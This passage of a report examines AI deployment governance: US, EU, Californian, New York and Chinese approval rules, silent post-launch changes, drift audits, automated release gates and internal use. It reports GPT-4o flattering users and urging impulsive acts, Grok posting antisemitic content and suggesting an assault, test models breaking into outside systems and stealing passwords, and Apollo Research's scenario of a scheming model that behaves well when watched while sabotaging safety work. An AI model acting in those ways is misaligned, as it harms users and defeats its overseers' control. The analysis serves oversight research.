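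The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) described the directive as current policy in March. On 5 June a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The procedure described here comes from the 2023 version, and an update could change it.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary a week after the order and asked how the department would limit the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a bill that would put some of the testing rules into law. That would make the rules harder to remove, because the executive branch can rewrite a directive on its own. Section 1061 of the National Defense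 Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026 already covers notification of waivers.

According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), a congressional watchdog reported in October 2026 that Pentagon weapons and projects with AI capabilities do not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines. Those guidelines are broader than the directive, so the finding does not show that anyone fielded a weapon without the approval the directive requires.

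### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training a model takes more than 10^25 computing operations. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that companies can sign to show how they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

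The safety chapter explicitly permits a company to continue developing a model, put it on the market or use it only if the company finds the risks acceptable. The company must set criteria for acceptable risk in advance, generally as measurable tiers of capability with a safety margin for error, and then assess the model against them. If it does not find the risks acceptable, it must act before going further, for example by adding safeguards and reassessing the model, restricting the release or withdrawing a model already on the market.

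The company makes this decision itself, by its own criteria. In a report to the Commission's AI Office, normally due by the time the model goes on the market, it must explain why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make them unacceptable. OpenAI's practice of writing down when its justification might no longer hold follows this requirement.

The AI Office does not approve general-purpose models before launch. From August 2026, however, the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand information, evaluate a model and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Restricting or withdrawing a model after launch works well if it is behind an interface but poorly if its weights have been published.

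The Code's main weakness is that a company can write lenient criteria for itself. However, it must write them before it sees the results and defend them to a regulator, neither of which OpenAI did with GPT-2.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply to large developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses similar figures because the company wrote it partly to comply with this law.

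The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a frontier model or to "use it extensively internally". According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the company must state which assessments and safeguards it has in place before either step and why it considers them adequate. The law counts a model as deployed once third parties can use it, unless they are mainly developing or evaluating it. The law does not define "extensively", so a company has some freedom to decide how much internal use requires a review.

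SB 53 does not specify who must make the decision or how much risk is too much. A company could comply with this part of the law by following a framework that lets its chief executive approve any model after reading a summary. But if the company promises a specific procedure, skipping it becomes unlawful. Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India broke only an agreement between two companies, but today a large developer could face a penalty in California for bypassing a review board named in its published framework.

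This gives companies a reason to promise less. A lawyer who reads "we will not deploy above this threshold" in a draft will probably suggest "we will consider whether to deploy". In February 2026, the month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop, but it gave other reasons, and nothing public suggests that the law was one of them.

A company can also change its framework shortly before a launch. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change and a justification, so it could relax a rule, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later, as long as it made no misleading statement in the meantime. In 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before the company had to meet it, and SB 53 would not have prevented that change.

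The law is more specific about what developers must publish than about what they must decide. When a large developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators, which it can do in a system card. It may publish these at launch, so outsiders get no chance to object first. It may also redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

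Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it proposes, the company sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but amendments made them confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

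A $1 million fine is small for the companies concerned. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for counting as large, earns that much in about 18 hours. One with $10 billion earns it in less than an hour, while the EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would cost the same company $300 million, or about 11 days of revenue. The fine will not stop a company that is willing to break SB 53 for a week's lead over a competitor. Such a company may care more about bad publicity, losing customers and a later lawsuit that uses its own framework as evidence against it.

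*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, defends this light approach as a way to gather evidence, since acting early may entrench rules that do not work and waiting may expose society to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards, requires them to disclose the evidence and gives the state some means to check it. Several contributors to the report now work for organizations with a stake in the law: one member of the writing group has moved to Anthropic, another has moved to the California office that receives the companies' reports, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

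According to the Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed were documented within a year, as models exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The law gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but most categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. If a model broke into a company's database without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer, the developer would probably not have to report it. The report recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also calls for stronger independent evaluation and a response to AI that fully automates AI research.

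In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have gone further than California's SB 53 by prohibiting a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Unreasonable" is vague, but courts apply similar standards in other areas and could have used this one to find that a launch should not have happened. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the text close to SB 53. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and repeat violations will carry penalties of up to $3 million. Illinois has also adopted a framework similar to California's.

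### China's filing system

Under measures in force since August 2023, China requires something close to permission before a company offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The company must first complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, this applies to most general chatbots. The measures do not cover a model that a company develops and uses without offering it to the public in mainland China.

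The procedure, which the law calls a filing, involves more than submitting a form. Provincial officials examine the documents and may test the service, and the national Cyberspace Administration makes the final check. The company launches once it has a filing number, so it has to wait if the officials do not act.

A technical standard sets numerical criteria, which the American rules lack. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses almost everything. The criteria have the same weakness as xAI's numerical rule, because users can keep rephrasing a forbidden question.

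The Cyberspace Administration had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. Its lists leave out applications that officials rejected or companies abandoned, so they can't be used to calculate how strict the system is.

The Chinese standard mostly covers content risks, such as politically forbidden speech, discrimination and infringement of others' rights. A chatbot can pass without anyone measuring how much it would help a novice make a biological weapon. A developer in California has to assess that kind of danger but does not need permission to launch.

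### Which duties each rule imposes

| Rule | Decide and document | Publish | Obtain permission | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Recommended | No | No | No legal consequence |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes, to keep the certificate | No | No | The organisation may lose its certificate |
| M-25-21 | Yes | Inventory of uses, with summaries of waivers and reclassifications | Only from an official of the same agency | The agency must stop the use |
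| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Yes | No | Yes, from three senior officials | The weapon does not proceed |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Summaries in some cases | No, but the Commission can intervene later | The company may not proceed |
| SB 53 | Yes, by the company's own framework | Yes | No | The company may be breaking its own framework |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Much as in SB 53 | Yes | No | Much as in SB 53 |
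| China's measures | Yes | Not the assessment | Yes, in practice | The service may not launch to the public |

Only China's measures require permission from outsiders. The Pentagon's three officials are independent of the team that builds a weapon, but they belong to the organisation that wants to use it. The Western rules on frontier models don't require a company to wait for a regulator's approval, but they all also apply when a company substantially changes a model after launch.

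### Paperwork without refusals

Critics object that such rules produce documents but never stop anything. In 2023 the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09, lengthening it from 15 pages to 24 and adding ethical principles and a go/no-go flowchart. Experts told Breaking Defense that the directive still did not forbid any weapon (*DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons*, 2023). A programme manager who completed every step could still build the weapon he had originally wanted.

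The objection applies even more strongly to SB 53, under which the company writes the rules, makes the decision and describes the result. Writing documents also takes staff time away from testing.

Defenders can answer that a low refusal rate does not prove that a review is useless. Suppose that 20 of 100 projects have a serious flaw. If the teams expect a strict reviewer, they may fix 18 of the flaws before submitting, and the reviewer refuses the other two projects. If the teams fix nothing and a careless reviewer notices only two flaws, the refusal rate is also 2%, but 18 flawed projects get through instead of none. The US Environmental Protection Agency refused few new chemicals but restricted many, so counting refusals would miss most of its influence.

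A record can also matter after a system launches. The NASA officials who approved Challenger's launch did not know that engineers had objected. M-25-21 requires the reviewer's comments to reach the official who signs, who could not later claim to be unaware of them. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. An employee who sees that a published assessment contradicts the internal one therefore has a specific discrepancy to report.

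This reply is persuasive when somebody who reads the record can act on it. For example, an EU official can order a company to withdraw a model, and a chief AI officer can decide that an agency was wrong to treat a use as low-impact. The reply is much weaker when the only readers are the people who wanted to launch. Outsiders cannot judge how strict a review was without knowing how many projects it changed, slowed or ended, and none of these rules requires organisations to publish that number. California must produce annual summaries of reported incidents starting in January 2027, but these will not show when a review led a company to hold back a dangerous model, because the company would have no incident to report.

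## Changes after launch that nobody approved, 2025 to 2026

Launch approval covers the system that reviewers examined, but a developer that hosts its model can change the system the next day, for every user at once and often without another review. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. Changes to the instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to post about "white genocide" in May and to praise Hitler in July. ChatGPT's model and the Grok bot kept their names, so users could not tell from the names that the products had changed.

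Each way of changing a deployed system can invalidate a different part of the original review. Further training changes the model's weights, so it can affect behaviour the trainers were not working on. Editing the system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer places before each conversation, takes minutes and doesn't change the weights. Adding a tool gives the model's existing abilities new consequences. Removing a filter lets users see answers the model would already have given without it. Switching a feature on for everyone doesn't change the model or its instructions, but it may extend a trial with 200 volunteers to an entire company.

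The behaviour of a model with a search tool can change even when the developer does nothing. In July 2025, xAI found that when users asked its new model, Grok 4, for its surname, the model searched the web and picked up a viral joke in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The company rewrote the model's instructions and published the changes, which Willison (2025) reproduces. The joke did not exist a week earlier, so a review that ended then could not have covered it.

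### The GPT-4o update

On Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was too sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), disclosed that some of the company's testers had sensed a problem before the launch.

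OpenAI improves a model partly by having it write answers, scoring them with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

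An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 1.0. If user ratings count for 30% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.85 to 0.72. Two teams each propose a change that adds ten percentage points to the weight of user ratings. With either change alone, the honest answer still scores higher, 0.80 to 0.76. With both, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.80 to 0.75. Neither team would have found the problem by testing only its own change.

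OpenAI tested the combined version offline, on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, which give a new version to a small number of users and compare their ratings and habits with those of other users. The users who received the new version seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that staff called this version HH. Users who had HH were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily.

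None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's published rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, prohibited sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

Some expert testers who had talked to the model told OpenAI that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing and that some testers worried more about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be accurate if the discussion never reached the formal findings, but then the people deciding on the launch received a weaker warning than their colleagues had given each other.

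OpenAI therefore had to choose between good test results and a vague objection from testers. It launched because users had responded well, and it later called this "the wrong call". This was close to an admission decision, since OpenAI had evidence and chose deliberately, but only some of that evidence could have stopped the launch. The tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI used its tests of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, and it had no rule for how much a tester's unease should count. The A/B tests were also a poor way to detect flattery, since people who enjoy being flattered will rate it highly.

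Late on Sunday, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began returning everyone to GG, a version from late March, a process that took about 24 hours. GG was one of the "last couple of" updates that Sam Altman had described as too sycophantic, so the rollback restored a model with a milder form of the same fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

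The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. HH was public for only a few days, so most of these cases probably involved other versions. The cases are better evidence about the months when OpenAI had no test for sycophancy than about HH as a single bad update.

OpenAI promised to explicitly approve model behaviour at each launch and to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch, and announce even subtle updates. It had expected the April update to be "fairly subtle" and had not announced it in advance.

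The promise gives testers' impressions a formal place in the decision, but it leaves open who approves the behaviour and how strong an objection has to be to count. Those gaps will matter when the next version is popular but feels slightly off to testers. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

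### Two changes to Grok's instructions

xAI's trouble began in Grok's instructions, not its training. Users of the social network X can tag Grok in a post and get a public reply. In February 2025 the bot briefly stopped using sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved edit to the prompt.

At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, somebody edited Grok's prompt again. Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about a baseball player's salary and the name of a streaming service. xAI already required a review of prompt changes, but Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the review was "circumvented". Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports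 that xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, add checks to prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

Less than two months later, Grok spent hours praising Hitler and posting antisemitic conspiracy theories. It also gave detailed suggestions for breaking into a user's house and assaulting him. xAI said the cause this time was an engineer's change to code other than the prompt, at about 11 p.m. on 7 July. The change reactivated a set of old instructions and attached them to the current ones. It was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the bot off.

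xAI found the cause by running experiments with different parts of the instructions removed. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) lists the lines it blamed. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. When an extremist tagged the bot, it matched the extremist's tone.

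xAI (2025) describes a careful routine for new models. Staff test the model alone, connect it to the bot and then test the combination, including its prompt. The account mentions no test of the code change that caused the July posts. xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, told lawmakers that the model's weights and training had not changed, Jewish Insider reported. If so, the model was still the one that xAI had tested, but the bot was not.

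The accident may not fully explain Grok's antisemitic posts. Czopek (2025) points out in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had deliberately changed Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. The Decoder reports that the New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions under prompts xAI had used at different times, and found that its answers changed. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose under the May prompt but gave an answer under the July one. xAI's own experiments suggest that the old lines caused the antisemitic posts, but the company had reason to prefer an explanation that blamed a bug rather than a deliberate decision.

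Members of Congress asked xAI which of the checks it promised in May it had introduced, and whether July's update had followed a different process (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025)). Lim's letter, which answered a different group of lawmakers, called the episode "a bug, plain and simple" and listed further pre-release testing among the remedies. A review of prompt edits could not have caught the July change, because nobody submitted a prompt edit. Publishing the prompt would not have helped much either, since people reading the current version could not have known that old lines were also active.

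Before each reply, a program could compare the full instructions reaching the model with the last approved copy and switch the bot off if they differed. This check would cover both incidents. The bot would go down whenever an engineer forgot to update the approved copy, but an occasional outage seems acceptable for a bot that posts publicly to millions of people. An employee who could change the approved copy on their own could still bypass the check.

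### Measuring silent change

Outsiders noticed the GPT-4o and Grok changes because they were obvious. Researchers look for subtler changes by asking a model the same questions at different times. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven kinds of task. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. GPT-4 also answered fewer sensitive questions and made more formatting mistakes in code, but it improved on questions that required combining several facts.

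Many readers concluded that GPT-4 was getting worse. The first version of the paper encouraged this by testing only prime numbers and reporting a fall in accuracy from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that a model could score 100% on such a test by calling every number prime, or 0% by calling every number composite. GPT-4 had mostly switched from the first answer to the second. The later figures come from a test with equal numbers of primes and composites. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on that test, so the June result of 51% fits their explanation. They also noted that the paper counted correct code as faulty if the model had wrapped it in formatting marks.

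Their criticism shows that a change in behaviour isn't necessarily a loss of ability, but the change can still do harm. A customer's software that ran GPT-4's code directly would have broken in June, whether or not the model could still program.

Later audits used more careful statistics. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) checked whether companies that host Meta's open Llama models were serving the models Meta had published. The researchers collected many answers to the same prompts from each service and from the original weights, then tested whether both sets could have come from the same model. Eleven of the 31 services failed. If each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, one or two would have failed by chance. A host may have a harmless reason for the difference, such as compressing the model to save money, but its customers were not getting the model Meta had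 evaluated.

Model names can also hide changes. Many developers offer a general name that they can redirect to a newer version at any time. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 under one such name twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which describes their result, criticises this study and the others it reviews for not stating how small a change their methods could detect.

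Models give varying answers even when nobody has changed them. Chen and colleagues found that the same version gave a different answer to a repeated question 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. At 7%, an auditor who repeats 500 questions should expect 35 different answers from an unchanged model. The standard deviation is √(500 × 0.07 × 0.93), or about 5.7, so the auditor should suspect a real change only above about 46, which is two standard deviations higher. An update that altered another 1% of answers would usually go unnoticed, even though 1% is a lot of answers for a model with hundreds of millions of users.

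### Features that arrive switched on

A supplier can also deploy a capability widely by turning it on for customers who already have the product. An employer may have approved a word processor years before it contained an assistant that reads every document. If 5% of the employer's 1,000 employees ever change the setting, the assistant will have 950 users if it is on by default and 50 if it is off. The supplier's default therefore affects the number of users far more than the employees' preferences do.

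Microsoft reversed such a choice with Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves pictures of the screen and uses AI to make them searchable. When Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024, it planned to turn the feature on by default on a new line of PCs. Security researchers showed that malicious software could easily read the stored text, which might include passwords and private messages. In June Microsoft made Recall optional and then postponed it. It added encryption, required users to confirm their identity, and made the feature generally available in April 2025. On employer-managed computers, an administrator now has to allow Recall and each employee has to choose to have pictures saved.

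Those are two separate approvals, one from the people responsible for the company's data and one from the person whose screen it appears on. But critics had to force the change, and they could do so only because Microsoft announced Recall before shipping it. When a feature arrives in a routine update, critics have no chance to object before it ships.

Controls meant to enforce approval can be off by default. GitHub lets a team require a second person's approval before anyone changes the main copy of its code, which for an AI company may include a system prompt. A new project does not have this requirement until an administrator adds it, and GitHub's classic version of the rule does not apply to administrators unless the team turns on another setting. A company can therefore truthfully tell customers that it uses software with approval controls, even if it has never turned them on.

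### When a change requires a new decision

The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to assess a model both before and after launch. A company must update its risk report when it has reason to believe its grounds for accepting the risk no longer hold. If the cause is a deliberate change, such as more training or a new tool, the company must finish reassessing the risk before it offers the changed model in the EU.

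In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI defines its own triggers for carrying out these duties. It will reassess a model covered by the EU's rules if further training materially changes the model's abilities, if new uses or integrations materially increase the risk, or if a serious incident occurs. Every six months it will also decide whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. Between full assessments it "may" run lighter tests, for example when it releases an updated model.

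The triggers concern cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI defines harmful manipulation mainly in terms of influence operations and other organised campaigns. A chatbot that flatters a troubled person fits none of these categories well. The April 2025 update would probably not have led to a reassessment under this framework, so OpenAI's separate promise to approve behaviour at each launch is still needed.

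In the United States, the FDA instead approves some changes to medical devices in advance. A manufacturer that retrains the AI in a device may otherwise need new authorisation each time. A law passed in December 2022 lets it submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their benefits and risks.

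For software that looks for fractures in X-rays, the plan might allow retraining on images from new hospitals, provided that the software still finds at least 92% of fractures in a set of images not used in training and raises false alarms on at most 10% of healthy patients. A version that meets both limits can be released without a new application, unless it also does something the plan doesn't cover, such as looking for tumours. The plan also needs to limit how many times developers can test on the same images, or a slightly inadequate version will eventually pass by luck.

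A plan like this suits a product with one purpose and a measurable result. ChatGPT has neither, and a list of permitted changes to its "personality" would be hard to write. A chatbot developer could still agree on narrower changes in advance, such as correcting a date in the prompt, and send everything else to a reviewer.

### Automated gates and missing evidence

Companies that release updates often use automated gates, programs that test a new version and decide whether it can go out. Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026), in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, describe one that an IT consulting firm uses for assistants that answer questions from a client's documents. The gate gives each test question one of four results:

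- "Not evaluable" if there are no test results.
- "Block" if the answer fails a blocking check, or any check on a fixed critical list that includes leaks of personal data.
- "Manual review" if it fails a less serious check.
- "Promote" otherwise.

The gate blocks a version if any question is blocked. If every question lacks results, the version is "not evaluable". Otherwise, if any question needs review or lacks results, a person has to look at the version. The gate promotes a version automatically only if every question gets "promote".

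Suppose a company tests a new version of its personnel assistant on 200 questions, and 197 answers pass every check. One answer reveals an employee's home address. On another, the AI model that grades the answers returns garbled output. On the last, the connection fails and the gate receives nothing. A team that averaged the available results would find 197 passes out of 198, or 99.5%, and would probably release the version, but the gate blocks it because one answer revealed the address.

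The team fixes the leak, so all 198 measured answers now pass. The average is 100%, but the gate still sends the version to a person because it treats the garbled grade as a failed check and the missing result as "not evaluable", and neither can count as a pass. The team has to rerun both questions or get a reviewer to accept the version without valid results for them.

This rule deals with missing results, but only for tests that somebody included. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in April 2025, so no result would have been missing. A required check that no expert tester objects might have helped, because the testers' unease would then have sent the update to manual review, though the reviewer could still have preferred the user ratings.

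A gate can also rely on a bad grader. Zeloni and colleagues tested two AI models as graders on 1,200 answers. Given one answer that the source documents supported and one that they did not, the cheaper model would score the supported answer higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The stronger model would do so 78% of the time. The cheaper model never returned garbled output and its explanations were plausible, so the rule about missing evidence would not have exposed the problem. Hosted graders can also change without notice, so the framework requires rechecking the grader whenever its version changes.

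A separate part of the gate estimates the probability that a new version's pass rate is more than three percentage points below the old version's. In its stricter setting, the gate flags the new version for review when this probability reaches 40% and blocks it at 80%. Zeloni and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of each situation to compare the gate with a simple rule that releases any version whose measured pass rate is no more than three points below the old version's.

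| True quality of the new version | Simple rule releases, 20 questions | Gate releases, 20 questions | Simple rule releases, 200 questions | Gate releases, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points worse | 41.8% | 33.0% | 29.3% | 22.2% |
| Unchanged | 59.7% | 51.4% | 82.1% | 76.2% |
| 5 points better | 76.7% | 71.5% | 99.8% | 99.4% |

Even with 200 questions, the gate releases more than a fifth of clearly worse versions. Adding questions helps more than using a more sophisticated rule. In the same simulated setting, the simple rule would need about 1,800 questions to cut the share of worse versions it releases to 5%.

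### Reviewing every change

The simulations also give a rough estimate of how much reviewer time it takes to check every update. Suppose a company makes 100 updates a year, of which five make the product five points worse and the rest don't change its quality. With 200 test questions, the gate stops about four of the five harmful updates and holds up about 23 harmless ones. If a person needs a day to examine each held update, that is about 27 days of work a year, compared with 100 days to review every update by hand. Exempting every update would take no reviewer time but would let all five harmful ones through.

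The size of a change is a bad guide to its risk, so exempting small changes from review would be a poor way to reduce the work. The text that xAI blamed for Grok's July posts was only a few lines long, and OpenAI expected its April update to be subtle. It makes more sense to consider what a change can affect and how many people will receive it before anyone can react. By that test, a new sentence in the prompt of a bot with millions of readers needs review, as does any tool that lets a model act on its own, but a new button colour doesn't.

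Review should not delay repairs, however. OpenAI edited ChatGPT's prompt on a Sunday night to limit the damage, and a rule requiring a week of testing would have left the flattery in place for that long. Staff on duty should be able to switch off a feature or restore an approved version immediately, and to make other emergency edits if somebody reviews them the next day. Edits that nobody reviews should expire, or emergency edits will become the easiest way to avoid review.

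Exemptions also accumulate. If each update makes a product two points worse and the gate allows a loss of three, all ten updates in a year may pass, leaving the product 20 points worse than the version somebody approved. The gate would detect this decline if it compared each new version with the last one a person reviewed in full, instead of with the previous one.

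## Use inside the company before any release, 2025 to 2026

A company's staff may use a model for months before anyone reviews it for launch. By 2026, staff were also letting new models work as agents, which run code and operate other software with little supervision. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced a one-day check before this kind of internal use. Between July and September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all confirmed that models under test had broken into real organisations' systems. By November, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

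### What a review at release misses

By the time a company reviews a model for release, the model may already have written code for the company's systems and helped to build its successor. Cancelling the release would keep the model from the public but would not undo that work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it.

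Their report, for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how an internal model can differ from the public version. Researchers sometimes work with a "helpful-only" model, which complies with every request, including harmful ones. The company has less reason to invest in safeguards for internal use, because a fault would not lose it customers and safeguards often make a model less capable. An internal agent may also have access to company secrets and, in the extreme case, to the software that monitors it.

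Only employees can notice a fault in an internal model, whereas outsiders noticed ChatGPT's flattery within days in April 2025. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* adds that visible problems often push companies to improve a public product. Internal use creates no such pressure, although it shapes the systems the public will get later.

### Apollo Research's two scenarios

Stix and colleagues focus on the danger that a company could lose control of an AI system and the danger that a few people could use one to gain enormous power.

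The argument about losing control starts from a commercial incentive. Skilled AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a company will want its best model to do their work. Training may have left that model with a goal its developers did not intend, because they rewarded the wrong behaviour or because good behaviour in training did not carry over to real work. More computing power and less supervision would help with almost any goal, so the model might behave well under observation while covertly pursuing something else, which researchers call scheming. If it also did the company's research, it could sabotage the safety work meant to expose it, and people would have less time to notice as AI sped up the research.

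In the other scenario, the model does what its users ask, and the danger comes from how few people can use it. A company might stop releasing its best systems to keep competitors from learning from them. Governments would then not know what the company could do, and its leaders could gain enough power to threaten democratic institutions.

The idea that training produces hidden long-term goals was still speculative in 2025. Researchers had seen scheming only in controlled experiments, where it was clumsy, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that there was no public evidence on how carefully companies treated their internal models. The events of 2026 support the more ordinary parts of their argument. Internal models did run with weaker safeguards, and companies did discover dangerous behaviour by encountering it. But Anthropic and OpenAI mostly found models using forbidden means to complete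 their assigned tasks, rather than pursuing secret goals. A gate on internal use is worthwhile in either case, because a model that steals a password can do the same damage whatever its reason for stealing it.

Stix and colleagues recommend testing for scheming before internal use and limiting access to the people who need it. They also recommend setting up a technical team and a separate board to oversee internal deployment.

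### What counts as a decision to deploy internally

Internal use can begin without a launch or similar event, so a rule has to specify how much use requires a decision. California's SB 53 applies to "extensive" internal use but doesn't define "extensive," and Anthropic and OpenAI have set their own thresholds.

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic covers every public model in its Risk Reports, but it covers an internal model only if the model's risks significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. The relevant risks are sabotage by the model and automation of research. At a minimum, the reports must include any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

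Anthropic also has to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds than any model it has publicly analysed. The 30 days start with the determination, and the policy sets no deadline for making it. If staff began using a model on 1 March and Anthropic made its determination on 1 April, it could publish the analysis as late as 1 May, after two months of use.

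When Anthropic deploys such a model internally between two Risk Reports, the next report must explain how the company made the decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. This gives staff a reason to write down their evidence at the time. However, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who have the final say on deployment, also approve the report that reviews their decision.

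Anthropic recommends stricter controls for the industry as a whole. It thinks that once AI can automate research, developers will probably need to prevent any employee, including the chief executive, from getting around the company's rules for internal use. Such controls would address Apollo's scenario about concentrated power, but Anthropic recommends them without promising to adopt them.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models OpenAI has released and "in some cases" to internal ones, but for internal models it considers only the risk that they circumvent oversight. Unusual skill at designing weapons would not bring an unreleased model under this framework, though OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework might cover it. If the remaining risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve a model for continued development and internal use.

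### Anthropic's 24-hour review

Anthropic used to give staff access to a new version of a model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Strong early results for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company later released only to selected partners, made Anthropic more cautious. In the model's system card, Anthropic describes a 24-hour review before staff could use the model widely as an agent.

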